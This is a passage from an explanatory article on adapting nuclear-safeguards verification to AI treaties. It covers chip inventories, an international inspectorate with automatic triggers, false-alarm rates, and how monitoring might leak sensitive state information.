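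This assumes that the two signs are independent, but a government with poor records might show both for innocent reasons. A judgment of the whole state is also harder to predict than a numerical limit, and a state that dislikes the result can more easily call it biased. Publishing limits for routine tests, and judging the whole state only if it exceeds them, would reduce that problem.

### Adapting these procedures to AI

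Krawec assessed whether 24 of the IAEA's tools could be used for AI. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant itemizes its material. Her equivalent is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" listing the chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment in use at a data center. She rates its feasibility as low for now because it would need an international body with the power to demand it. As she describes it, the report would cover only hardware "in use", so it would miss chips still in boxes, which were the largest omission in the estimate for the invented state.

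She thinks the most practical first step is a public database of open information about AI, because researchers could build it without any government's permission. If it included shipping records, as she suggests, it could help inspectors decide which discrepancies to pursue, but it could not show that a list was complete.

Andersson Sundén, who works with arms-control data at Uppsala University, and two co-authors studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, they propose a new international inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual reading could automatically trigger an inspection. They favor automatic triggers because states rarely demand a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful ally.

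Automatic triggers would spare governments from making accusations, but someone would still have to choose the limits. If the inspectorate tested 1,000 sites every week and 1 percent of honest sites gave an unusual reading each time, it would have 520 false alarms a year. To have only about five, it would need a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, and it would then miss more real violations. It could send a written question after the first unusual reading and an inspector only after several.

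Daley warns that better monitoring could make states less willing to cooperate. A detailed list of chips would help a rival estimate how quickly a country could start a large AI project and which sites do military work. Fearing this, a state might share less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty could then demand stricter checks, which would reveal still more. He proposes that monitoring systems disclose as little as possible beyond whether the state has complied, and that the inspected state be able to verify what inspectors have collected and kept. He admits some leakage is unavoidable.

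Daley also wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. A group of scientific experts did this for nuclear test monitoring, and negotiators later built its work into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the work took two decades. For AI, Daley recommends short, repeated trials, which could begin as separate national exercises. If a few dozen data centers listed their chips and outsiders then counted them, negotiators could base a tolerance on a measured error rate instead of an assumed 1 percent.
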